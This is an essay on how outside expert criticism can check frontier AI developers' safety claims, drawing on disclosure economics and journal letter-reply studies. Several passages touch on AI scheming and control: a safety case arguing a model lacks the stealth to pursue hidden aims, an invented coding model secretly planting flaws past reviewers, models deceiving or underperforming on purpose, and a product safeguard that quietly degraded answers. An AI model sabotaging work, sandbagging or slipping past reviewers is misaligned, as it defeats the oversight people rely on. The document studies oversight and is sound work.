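# Structured expert criticism as a check on frontier AI safety claims

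## What AI companies claim about safety, and how a claim can change

In structured expert criticism, outside specialists challenge a particular claim in a published document, under rules known in advance, and the author is expected to answer them. Scientific journals and courts that hear opposing expert witnesses use versions of it. In artificial intelligence, the claims come from the few companies that develop "frontier" models, meaning models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. These companies publish documents arguing that their models are safe enough to use. They also hold most of the evidence, decide how much of it to release, and earn money from selling the models. The practical question is when outside criticism makes a company change its claims or its conduct.

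### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Developers publish a system card, which some call a model card, with a new model to report its abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It runs to more than 200 pages, and Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. The card supports Anthropic's decision to release the model to the general public with blocks on risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and to give vetted organisations the same model with fewer blocks. That decision rested partly on the conclusion that the model could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. Anthropic said it held this judgement with some uncertainty.

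A risk report is a developer's periodic written assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary rulebook for such risks, commits the company to one every three to six months. A system card covers a new release, while a risk report covers every model the company has on the market, plus some that only its staff use, and must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive the report after that decision. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily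 on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that a model secretly pursuing its own aims could do severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a working understanding of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two. A safety case can help a developer decide whether to deploy a system, let outsiders check the reasoning, and inform users and regulators. It is not always clear which of these purposes a given case served. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability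 Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the argument in deciding to deploy the model. Safety cases also overlap with other kinds of safety document. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* from February 2026, for instance, has the numbered claims and sub-claims of a safety case.

### Why most of the evidence stays inside

Anthropic's policy gives four main grounds for redacting published documents: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The public-safety ground is easy to accept in principle, since a detailed account of how a safeguard fails would help people get past it. Intellectual property is harder for an outsider to judge, because the same paragraph can be both a trade secret and central to the safety argument. For example, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October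 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers.

Readers can see where a document has been redacted, but much of the private data (the evidence that a company holds and the public cannot see) never enters a document at all. This includes raw test logs, answers to staff surveys, and the behaviour of models that only employees use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect such data to matter more over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers. Criminals and states already misuse AI, which gives developers a reason to publish less about their defences. And as systems grow more complex, and perhaps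 more able to deceive or to underperform on purpose, outsiders learn less from seeing only their final output.

### The anatomy of a claim

An invented example shows how such a document hangs together. A developer wants its engineers to use a new model, Heron, to write code, and publishes this argument:

- **Conclusion:** the risk that Heron secretly damages the company's code is very low.
  - **Sub-claim A:** Heron is bad at hiding flaws. *Evidence:* the developer told Heron to hide a flaw in each of 200 programs, and reviewers found 190 of them.
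  - **Sub-claim B:** engineers check Heron's code before anyone uses it. *Evidence:* in a survey of 20 engineers, 18 said that they do.

A critic can attack this argument at any level. Perhaps one of the 18 engineers never answered the question and the developer counted the silence as a yes. Perhaps the reviewers in the test knew that every program contained a flaw, whereas engineers in their normal work don't know whether a program has one. Safety engineers call this second objection a defeater, a specific doubt that, if true, breaks a step in the argument. The critic can also accept both sub-claims but deny that they are enough to establish the conclusion. Reviewers missed 5% of the flaws, so if Heron sabotaged 1,000 programs, about 50 flaws would get through, and even one might be enough to cause harm.

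Real claims can rest on evidence as thin as Heron's. Anthropic based its February 2026 conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, as METR noted in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### What counts as structured criticism

A tester who gets Heron to hide 30 flaws instead of 10 has produced a new fact about Heron. A critic instead examines whether the facts support the conclusion, and may do so without using the model.

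Auditing is closer to expert criticism. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims that ends in an assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. This requires a standard to audit against and, for frontier AI, deep access to private data. A critic can start without either, and produces an objection for the claim's author to answer. One team may well do all of these things, but the results differ and need different kinds of answer.

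General protest can be fast and effective even without a fixed procedure. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the model had a safeguard that detected requests for help in building frontier language models and made its answers less effective without telling the user. The safeguard was described in the system card, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote of a "huge outcry" once people noticed. Within two days the company had changed course, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, and such requests now go to one of its Opus models instead, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Customers could see at once why the hidden version was objectionable. A badly worded survey question in the evidence on sabotage would probably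 not provoke a similar protest, and a structured procedure would have to prove useful by catching flaws of that sort.

Anthropic's rules for outside review of its risk reports come close to such a procedure. The rules set the topics: whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning holds, where the reviewer disagrees, what would reduce the risk, and whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish, but the rules do not require Anthropic to reply.

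### Five grades of response

Institutions' responses to criticism range from silence to reversal. A five-grade outcome scale lets readers compare cases from different fields. The examples assume that a critic has pointed out both that the survey question went unanswered and that the reviewers were forewarned.

| Grade | Response | What Heron's developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No answer | Says nothing. |
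| 2 | Answer without change | Explains why it thinks the forewarning made little difference, and leaves the document alone. |
| 3 | Corrected detail | Changes "18 of 20" to "17 of 20, with one engineer not answering". |
| 4 | Changed argument or evidence | Repeats the test with reviewers who do not expect flaws, publishes the result, and still concludes that the risk is very low. |
| 5 | Changed conclusion or decision | Raises the risk to "low", or bars Heron from sensitive code. |

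The scale records what the institution did, not whether the critic was right. Grade 2 is the proper response to a bad objection, and some good objections do not call for grade 5. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research but found the published evidence inadequate to establish it, so complete success for METR's criticism on that point would have meant grade 4.

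The reversal over Fable 5 was a grade 5 response, though it was a response to protest. Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes contains a small and unusually well-documented example of grade 3. Readers had pointed out that one of the company's thresholds, about AI doubling the rate of progress, could refer to either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic rewrote the definition to make clear that it meant the growth of capabilities, credited the readers, and said that the substance had not significantly changed.

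### Independence, access and incentives

Whether criticism reaches the higher grades plausibly depends on who the critic is, including how independent they are of the institution, and on what they can see. Anthropic bars organisations and individuals with a financial interest in the company from acting as reviewers, as well as individuals who have a relative, partner or housemate working there. The company still picks the reviewers, although the Trust must approve its choice.

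The second condition is access to private data. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer receives the risk report redacted only where the law requires it or to protect the company's legal rights, and the company asks for public comments within 30 days. But Anthropic must arrange a full review only when a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusion. In other cases, the Trust can request one.

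A critic's incentives also matter, meaning what the critic gains or risks by speaking. A person with no ties to a company may have no reason to spend months on its paperwork; the review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about a day a week for three months. A reviewer with privileged access has a reason to do the work, but also a reason to avoid losing that access. Anthropic's policy warns against using teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so the warning doesn't cover teams that depend on them heavily but not entirely.

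These conditions are in tension because the developer controls the data and can ask for something in return for access. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the research. When METR reviewed the February report, for example, Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it. Critics with better data may therefore be less free to speak.

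### Why the effect is hard to measure

The effect of criticism is the difference between what an institution did and what it would have done without the criticism. Nobody can observe what it would have done, and the obvious substitutes for that observation are misleading.

One substitute is to compare criticised claims with uncriticised ones. Suppose developers revise 10 of 20 criticised claims and 2 of 20 others. Criticism then seems to raise the revision rate from 10% to 50%. But critics tend to choose claims that look wrong. If the developers' own staff would have made 8 of those 10 revisions anyway, criticism led to only 2 extra revisions among the 20 claims, a gain of 10 percentage points instead of 40. The comparison can also understate the effect of criticism, if critics target the most important claims and companies defend those hardest.

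Comparing a claim before and after criticism can mislead, because the institution may have been about to change it for other reasons. In March 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by one of its models was under control. In August Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on safety, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". This would be scored in a simple count as a grade 5 success for the reviewer. But Anthropic's September system card attributed the change to recent disclosures of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The review may also have contributed, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

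Private corrections are the hardest to count. According to METR (2025), both the risk report and METR's review of it went through several revisions before publication during a 2025 pilot review, and Anthropic (2025) confirmed that it had edited its text in response to reviewers. Someone who reads only the final report sees neither the objections nor the text removed because of them, and would conclude that criticism had no effect at the stage where it may work best. METR has since made part of this record public by publishing two versions of some reviews, one for the developer's original text and one for the revised text. There is no such record when a developer expects a review and therefore writes a more careful claim or builds a better safeguard from the start.

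### Why journals and courts are relevant

Anthropic made regular risk reports a requirement only in February 2026, so the direct record is short. Journals and courts have a longer one, and some experiments assign experts to sides at random, which avoids the problem of critics choosing their targets. These settings are similar enough to be informative, because an author or litigant with a stake in the outcome makes a claim, knows more about the evidence than the audience does, and faces an expert who is looking for mistakes. The differences mostly make things harder for critics of AI companies. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after twelve weeks, so a critique that took a year would concern a model the company had already replaced, while a critique of a scientific paper might still be useful after that long. AI companies also keep more secret. Scientists can often repeat a colleague's experiment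 and a court can order a party to hand over documents, but hardly anyone outside a frontier developer could rebuild its model to check a result. A journal editor can also print an objection beside the article, and a judge can make a witness answer a question. A system card has no editor or judge, so the developer who wrote it decides whether an objection deserves a reply.

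## What theory predicts about hidden evidence and opposing experts

Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled situations in which one party holds the evidence and another has to judge it. Usually the first is a seller who knows the quality of a product and the second is a buyer who doesn't. A developer that knows how its own safety tests went is in much the same position as the seller. The models show when readers can work out the truth from what an author with a stake in the outcome chooses to publish, when an opponent would help, and whether anyone would want to be that opponent.

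### Why readers should treat silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxed apples. Customers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. Suppose the label reads "at least six apples". A seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more, so customers conclude that the box holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller expects customers to reason this way and so prints the true number.

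Milgrom (1981) proved a more general version in *Good News and Bad News*. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot falsify them. He would reveal everything if withholding data lowered the buyer's estimate of the product, so that estimate is never lower than the full data would support. A rational buyer's estimates are also correct on average, so if none are too low, none can be too high, and all must be correct. The buyer assumes that any missing data is unfavourable, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

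This result requires not only a ban on lying but also claims that the buyer can easily check. In Grossman's example, a patient can verify a doctor's number of malpractice suits, but nobody can verify the doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A full account of the doctor's contribution to ulcer research might be true and useful, but the patient could need four years of medical school to follow it. Many AI safety claims are closer to the ulcer research than to the apples. The apple buyer also gets the missing data by opening the box, whereas someone who reads that the risk of sabotage is "very low" may never find out whether it was. When quality is too hard to verify, Grossman's seller can offer a guarantee against something observable, such as a car breaking down. A guarantee works less well against a catastrophe too large for the seller to pay for.

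The buyer must also know what there is to disclose. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can detect withholding, and noted that the model would change if only the salesman knew how many data points there were. He also worked out a case in which the buyer has time to look at only a few data points. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer isn't fooled on average but learns less than under full disclosure. Even a 200-page system card is a selection of this kind, and readers usually can't tell how many tests were left out.

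### When the author may have a good reason

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. His answer was that shareholders cannot be sure the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the same idea. Because investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, managers disclose only part of what they know. The mathematics is the same if a safety claim's author has the evidence but is sometimes forbidden to publish it.

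Suppose the quality of the evidence behind a safety claim is equally likely to be any number from 0 (worthless) to 1 (conclusive). With probability *p* the author must stay silent, however good the evidence is, and readers can't see whether this has happened. Let *t* be the quality readers assign to a silent author's evidence. An author who is free to publish will disclose evidence better than *t* and hide anything worse.

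The silent authors are therefore a mixture. A share *p* of all authors had to stay silent, and their evidence has an average quality of 1/2. A further share (1 − *p*)*t* chose to hide, and their evidence averages *t*/2. Readers who get the average right assign to silence

*t* = [*p* × 1/2 + (1 − *p*)*t* × *t*/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*]

which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*t*² + 2*pt* − *p* = 0. The positive solution is

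*t* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

The total share of authors who stay silent is √*p*, so when a few authors have a good excuse for silence, many more can hide evidence.

| Chance that the author must stay silent (*p*) | Authors hide evidence below (*t*) | Share of all authors who are silent | Share of silent authors with no good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | – |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
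| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |

If no author has a real duty of secrecy (*p* = 0), Grossman's result holds and everyone discloses. If one author in ten has such a duty, about one in three says nothing, and most of those are hiding weak evidence. Readers still aren't deceived on average, because they value undisclosed evidence at 0.24, which is its average quality. But they can't tell an author who is hiding evidence of quality 0.05 from one who is forbidden to show evidence of quality 0.9.

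Redaction for security fits this model fairly well because some redactions are plainly necessary, which lets others pass as necessary too. The same is true of redaction for commercial reasons, such as those Anthropic gave for redacting METR's evidence. But the model assumes that good and bad evidence are equally likely to require secrecy. This is doubtful for security, because the passage most useful to an attacker often describes a weakness. If so, readers should judge a redacted passage even less favorably than the formula implies.

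A trusted reader who sees the hidden text can repair much of the damage without publishing any of it. If this reader reports truthfully which redactions were necessary, authors without a good reason can no longer pass for authors who have one, so they disclose, as in the apple market. Authors with a good reason also gain, because readers now value their silence at 0.5 instead of 0.24. A developer that has strong evidence and a good reason not to publish it should therefore want such a reader.

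Suppose *p* is 0.1 and an unreliable checker exposes only half of the unjustified redactions, passing the rest as necessary. Suppose also that the only consequence of exposure for the author is that the true quality becomes known. A redaction that passes now looks more innocent, and the same algebra raises the hiding threshold from 0.24 to 0.30. More authors therefore try to hide something, but fewer succeed (13% of all authors instead of 22%). The check still helps, but less than one would expect from counting exposed redactions.

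### What an opponent adds

All of this relies on sceptical readers, but real readers often believe what they are shown. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) compared a sophisticated decision-maker, who asks why something is missing, with an unsophisticated one, who learns only from the information provided. Competition between parties with opposed interests can protect the unsophisticated decision-maker.

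Suppose a reader assumes average quality, 0.5, whenever nobody produces the evidence. The developer publishes evidence of quality above 0.5 and hides the rest, where the true average is 0.25. If a critic has the same files and wants the reader's estimate to be as low as possible, the critic publishes everything below 0.5. Together they reveal all the evidence, although neither cares whether the reader learns the truth.

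When only one side holds the data, the process fails at the critic's step. A critic who has the relevant file in one case out of five leaves four-fifths of the bad evidence hidden, and adding critics doesn't help if they all lack the same file. The parties' interests must also really conflict, since a rival developer whose own model has the same weakness might prefer not to bring it up.

### Why two advocates can find more than one investigator

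Milgrom and Roberts took the evidence as given. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would make the effort to find it. In their model, a decision-maker can't verify how hard an investigator worked or write a contract based on the quality of the findings, so the investigator's pay has to depend on the decision that follows. As Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) summarise the argument in *Sequential Advocacy*, conflicting pieces of evidence cancel out. An investigator who finds a strong argument on each side therefore doesn't change the decision, and earns the same as one who found nothing.

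The developer of Heron, the invented coding model, must choose whether to widen its use, restrict it or leave the rules alone. One search looks for evidence in favour of widening and another for evidence in favour of restriction. Each costs $10,000 of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. If both searches succeed or both fail, the rules stay as they are.

With two advocates, each earns a prize only if the decision goes their way, which happens when they find something and their opponent doesn't. The probability of that is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A prize of about $41,700 covers each advocate's effort, and the expected total payment to both is $20,000.

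A single investigator who has already found a case for widening doesn't want to find one for restriction, because she would then lose the prize. To make her search both sides, the prize for any change in the rules must be at least $125,000. At that level she wins it 48% of the time, for an expected $60,000, which is three times what the advocates cost. If each search succeeds at least half the time, no prize tied to the decision will make her do both.

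The argument is about pay, so it is weaker for an investigator who takes pride in thoroughness or wants a reputation for balance. It also requires that both advocates can find evidence. If the developer's files are closed and the advocate for restriction has a 5% chance of finding evidence instead of 40%, the prize needed to make that search worthwhile rises eightfold, to about $333,000. If the chance is zero, no prize is large enough, and the decision-maker hears only one side.

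Beniers and colleagues point out that if both advocates search at once and one finds evidence early, the other can at best bring the decision back to the status quo, and will give up unless that outcome is also rewarded. Motivating the second advocate costs less if they start after the first has reported, because the reward can then depend on what was reported. Published criticism naturally follows this order, though working in sequence takes longer. The result also implies that critics should be rewarded for showing that a claim is unproven, even if they don't prove the opposite.

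The strongest available opponent is also not necessarily the best choice. In *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009), an adviser whose opinion differs more from the decision-maker's has more reason to gather information, partly in the hope of changing the decision-maker's mind, but discloses less of what they find. A committed sceptic of a developer's safety claims might read the whole safety case and then fail to report the parts that hold up.

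### Who should bear the burden of proof

The critic in Milgrom and Roberts's model needs the data, and so does the advocate for restriction. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) showed how opponents can be useful even when one is much better informed. Shin compared an adversarial procedure, in which two parties argue before an arbitrator, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. The adversarial procedure does better even if the arbitrator knows as much on average as the two parties, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof well when neither side produces decisive evidence.

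For example, suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The developer can prove that a safe system is safe 90% of the time, and the critic can prove that an unsafe system is unsafe 30% of the time. An arbitrator working alone would find proof 60% of the time in either case, which is the average of the two. When the lone arbitrator finds nothing, the odds are still even, so tossing a coin in those cases gives a wrong ruling 20% of the time overall. When neither the developer nor the critic can produce proof, the system is probably unsafe, because this happens with 10% of safe systems and 70% of unsafe ones. The arbitrator should then rule against the developer, and will be wrong in only 5% of all cases.

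The advantage comes entirely from the difference in how often each party can prove its case. If each could do so 60% of the time, silence from both would carry no information, and the adversarial error rate would also be 20%. Shin's 1996 version of the paper describes this as increasing returns to a party's information.

Shin's procedure can work with one-sided data, but only if the arbitrator knows how well informed the developer is and whether it is free to speak. If secrecy stops the developer from showing its proof half the time, silence from both sides lowers the chance that the system is safe only from 50% to 44%, and the burden of proof loses most of its effect. The procedure also needs an arbitrator, which a system card does not have.

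Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested Shin's hypothesis in the laboratory and found that their decision-makers did not draw the inferences he described. Those who heard two opposing parties leaned more towards splitting the money equally. This is a problem for the theory because an arbitrator who splits the difference rewards whichever side makes the more extreme claim.

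Other models are less favourable to relying on opposing parties. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the neutrality of an ideal investigator and find that neither system is always better. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find the adversarial system cheaper for a given level of justice, but its outcomes can be very unequal because each side's wealth limits what it can spend on investigation. Few outside critics could match a frontier developer's budget.

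### The critic's own calculation

These models mostly assume that the critic turns up. A critic who thinks only of their own interests will do so if

*h* × *R* > *c* + *r* × *L*

where *h* is the chance of being heard, *R* the reward if that happens, *c* the cost of the work, *r* the chance of retaliation and *L* the loss it would cause. Retaliation could mean a lawsuit, a lost contract or simply no invitation next time.

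The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took roughly 78 working days, or about $47,000 of work at an assumed $600 a day. Suppose a critic doing similar work has a 20% chance of changing the claim, which would bring them $50,000 in reputation and future work, and a 5% chance of losing $100,000 through retaliation. The expected reward is $10,000 and the expected cost, including time, is $52,000, so the critic doesn't do the work. Yet if the correction would be worth $1 million to the public, the criticism would have an expected value of $200,000, about four times its cost, with nearly all of that value going to people other than the critic.

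*Economic analysis and the resolution of public law disputes* makes the same observation about people who challenge laws and public decisions in court. A case often benefits society more than it benefits whoever brings it, so the legal system should encourage such challenges, for example by letting a wide range of people bring them. The equivalent for safety documents would be to offer critics a fee, a publication that counts towards an academic career, or a guaranteed reply (which raises *h*).

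Having more potential critics can make things worse. Suppose two companies use Heron, a review would cost $50,000, and each company would gain $100,000 from one. Either would pay if it were sure that the other wouldn't, but each would rather wait for the other to pay. If they behave alike and decide independently, each waits half the time, and nobody pays in 25% of cases. With ten such companies, the chance that nobody pays rises to 46%, because each can rely on more others. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find a related effect among experts who already have evidence. When disclosure is costly, experts may reveal less if they expect others to reveal more, and the reader can end up worse off with more experts.

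In *When Olson Meets Dahl* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2017), free riding among members leads interest groups that pool their money to pick lobbyists with moderate preferences.

Access to private data raises *h*, but the prospect of losing that access adds to *L*. A critic with access can reduce the risk of losing it without staying silent, by pointing out the wrong number in the survey but softening their criticism of the conclusion.

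### Predictions

The models make several predictions that evidence from journals, courts and AI reviews could contradict:

- When redacted passages later become public, they should on average be less favourable to the author than the passages published at the start. Authors should redact less once a competent outsider starts checking the reasons.
- Two opposing experts should uncover more than one neutral expert who gets the same total pay, provided that both can reach the evidence. Closing the files to one of them should remove most of the advantage.
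- Critics with private data should obtain changes to arguments and conclusions (grades 4 and 5) more often than critics with only public documents, whose successes should be mainly corrected details. Among critics with access, those who depend on the developer for more of it should challenge conclusions less often.
- If Shin is right, a rule that treats an unproven safety claim as false should improve decisions even when critics see nothing private. If decision-makers behave as they did in Block and Parker's laboratory, it should do little.
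- Unpaid criticism should be scarce, and should come mostly from people with a private reason to provide it, such as rivals, committed opponents and researchers building a reputation. Paying or assigning a named critic should produce more of it than inviting everyone to comment.

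## Journal letters, author replies and invited commentary

Scientific journals have run a form of structured criticism for decades. A reader who finds a fault in an article can send the editor a short critique, usually called a letter or comment, and the editor can print it with the authors' reply. The Ecological Society of America (ESA) follows a typical procedure, set out in its *Comments and Replies (Ecosphere)*. A critic submits a Comment pointing out errors of fact or interpretation, and a specialist editor evaluates it, usually with two outside reviews. The journal's staff then invite the authors to write a Reply, according to later guidelines from ESA (2022). Because these exchanges are public, researchers have been able to study how often critiques are published, how authors answer and whether other scientists notice.

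### How often journals print criticism

*Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest count of journals that accept critiques. It covers the instructions to authors of 330 journals, the 15 with the highest impact factors (a measure of average citations) in each of 22 fields. Only 207 (63%) offered any way to submit a critique. All 15 journals in clinical medicine did, compared with 7 in computer science, 3 in economics and business, and 2 in mathematics. Of the 123 journals that offered no way, 83 belonged to the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines require journals to allow debate after publication. These 83 could claim to comply only because the guidelines also accept debate on outside websites such as PubPeer, where anyone can comment on a paper.

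Journals that accept critiques often restrict them. Among policies that gave a number, the median limits were 1,000 words and 12 weeks from the article's publication, though far more policies gave a number for length than for time. Medical journals were the strictest. The *New England Journal of Medicine* allowed letters of 175 words within three weeks, and *The Lancet* allowed 250 words within two weeks. A word limit at least saves readers' time, but a deadline is harder to defend because a flaw in an analysis remains a flaw after the deadline passes. When the statistician Doug Altman objected to *PLoS Medicine*'s four-week limit, its editors accepted this point and agreed to take later letters, but kept a limit of 750 words (Barbour, Cohen and Yamey, 2005, *Editors' Reply*).

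Hardwicke and colleagues measured how much criticism these policies produce by randomly sampling 2,066 research articles from the 2018 issues of the journals that accepted critiques. By 2021, 39 of the articles (1.9%) had at least one critique linked from their web page, and in 15 of the 22 fields none did. Because some journals fail to link critiques to their targets, the team also counted the critiques among the items it had sampled, and they made up 5.6%. By either measure, most articles in the world's most prominent journals receive no published critique.

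Psychology seems to do worse, even though the field has spent more than a decade worrying about findings that other laboratories cannot reproduce. *How Do Psychology Journals Handle Postpublication Critique?* reports that 23% of 100 randomly chosen psychology journals and 38% of the 100 most prominent explicitly offered an option for critiques in 2023. The same study checked two samples of 101 articles from 2020 and found a critique of one article in the sample from prominent journals and of none in the random sample. Whamond (2026), in *Post-publication reviewing*, recalls reading many pages of journal policies as a student. Some journals described every type of article they would accept, others gave a vague list, and few were open about whether they took critiques. Critics have less reason to write a critique if they cannot tell whether the editor will consider it.

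The scarcity fits the theoretical prediction that few people will do this work unpaid. It doesn't prove that flaws go unreported, since some articles have no serious flaws and critics may raise others in their own papers. But critics tend to target articles with more early citations, which suggests that many other articles escape scrutiny because they get little attention. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 3,000 critical letters in *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) and a group of physics journals. If critics chose targets at random, the average target would be at the 50th percentile of its journal for early citations. It was at about the 68th in *PNAS* and the 54th in *Physical Review Letters*. Chen and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a paper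 with more readers is more likely to reach someone who spots a problem and writes in.

### What authors do when someone criticises them

The 39 criticised articles in Hardwicke and colleagues' sample drew 58 critiques. Authors left 14 of these, about a quarter, unanswered (grade 1 on the outcome scale). They replied to the other 44, and in 41 of those replies they asserted that their main claims still stood, so most of the answered critiques led to no change (grade 2). Two critiques led to a published correction. At most 3 of the 58 could have led to a changed conclusion in the authors' reply (grade 5), and the true number may be lower, because an author who doesn't assert that the claims stand has not necessarily withdrawn them.

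The critiques were mostly easy to resist. Their median length was about 250 words, and 51 of the 58 contained no new data or analysis. Only three critiques addressed articles that said their data were available, and five more addressed articles that offered data on request. A critic who can't rerun the analysis is left to argue that the authors should have interpreted their result differently. This was by far the most common type of objection, and authors can answer it with a counter-argument. Authors offered new analyses in four replies and new data in two.

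Hardwicke and colleagues also excluded retracted articles, so their sample leaves out the most serious cases. One example is the *Nature* paper on moralising gods, which its authors retracted after critics showed that the conclusion depended on how they had treated missing data. Such cases are rare enough that including them would probably not change the findings much.

A good reply need not concede anything, so it also matters whether authors answer the objection. Gøtzsche and colleagues examined this in the *BMJ*, a medical journal that posts readers' comments online with little filtering. Of 350 research papers from 2005 to 2007, 105 (30%) drew a criticism that, if correct, could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. That is a far higher share than Hardwicke and colleagues found, which suggests that much criticism goes unpublished where journals filter it more heavily. Authors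 responded in 47 of the 105 cases. Two editors rated the severity of each criticism, and the average was the same for the criticisms that authors answered and for those they ignored. Among the answered criticisms, severity was unrelated to how adequate the reply was. Both results suggest that authors did not feel obliged to deal with the most damaging objections first.

The editors also rated the replies more favourably than the critics did, with an average of 1.4 against 2.3 on a scale where a higher score meant a less adequate answer. Critics may be hard to satisfy, or editors may be lenient towards papers they chose to publish. We can't tell which from the ratings, but they show that the results of a study of reply quality depend heavily on who judges the replies. Schriger and Altman (2010), in *Inadequate post-publication review of medical research*, wrote that the few earlier studies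 had also consistently found post-publication review in medicine inadequate.

Public replies may understate how often authors change their minds, because some who defended their claims in print may have stopped relying on them without saying so. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* collected statements from 13 psychology researchers who had lost confidence in one of their own published findings. A survey across several disciplines suggested that losing confidence in this way is common but rarely reaches the public record.

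Authors are much more responsive to criticism before publication. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* reports that authors changed the manuscript in response to 82% of reviewers' comments that called for an answer. They always complied when a reviewer raised a problem with the reporting of statistics. They complied less often when requests required more work, making a change 52% of the time when reviewers identified a problem with the methods and 37% of the time when they suggested a different or additional analysis. Authors may resist published critiques more partly because many reviewers' comments concern only wording, and nobody has yet cited the draft. But the editor can also still refuse to publish the draft, and a letter-writer has no comparable power.

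### Correction letters that anyone could check

In most of these exchanges, an outsider can't easily tell whether the critic was right. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, avoided this problem by making criticisms that anyone could check. Before a clinical trial starts, its researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a success. A paper that reports only the best outcomes can therefore mislead badly. To prevent this, CONSORT, a widely used set of reporting guidelines, asks authors to report every registered outcome and declare any changes. CONSORT listed all five journals that the project studied as endorsers.

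For six weeks in late 2015, the team checked all 67 trials published in those journals against their protocols or registry entries. It found undeclared discrepancies in 58 and sent a correction letter about each of those trials. Checking every trial kept the team from selecting the weakest or most famous papers, a problem that affects most records of criticism. The team kept to the journals' word limits and deadlines, used standard wording, and did not comment on anyone's motives. Each trial took one to seven hours of work. Feedback from the trials' authors later exposed two mistakes in the team's coding of 756 discrepancies.

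The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected all 20 of its letters and *JAMA* all 11. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, but took an average of 150 days, although it gave critics only two weeks to write. The *BMJ* immediately posted both of its letters online, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* did the same with all five. Only the *BMJ* corrected a trial report. *Annals* corrected one article's statement about data sharing, after the team reported that the company behind the trial had refused to release a protocol that the article described as available.

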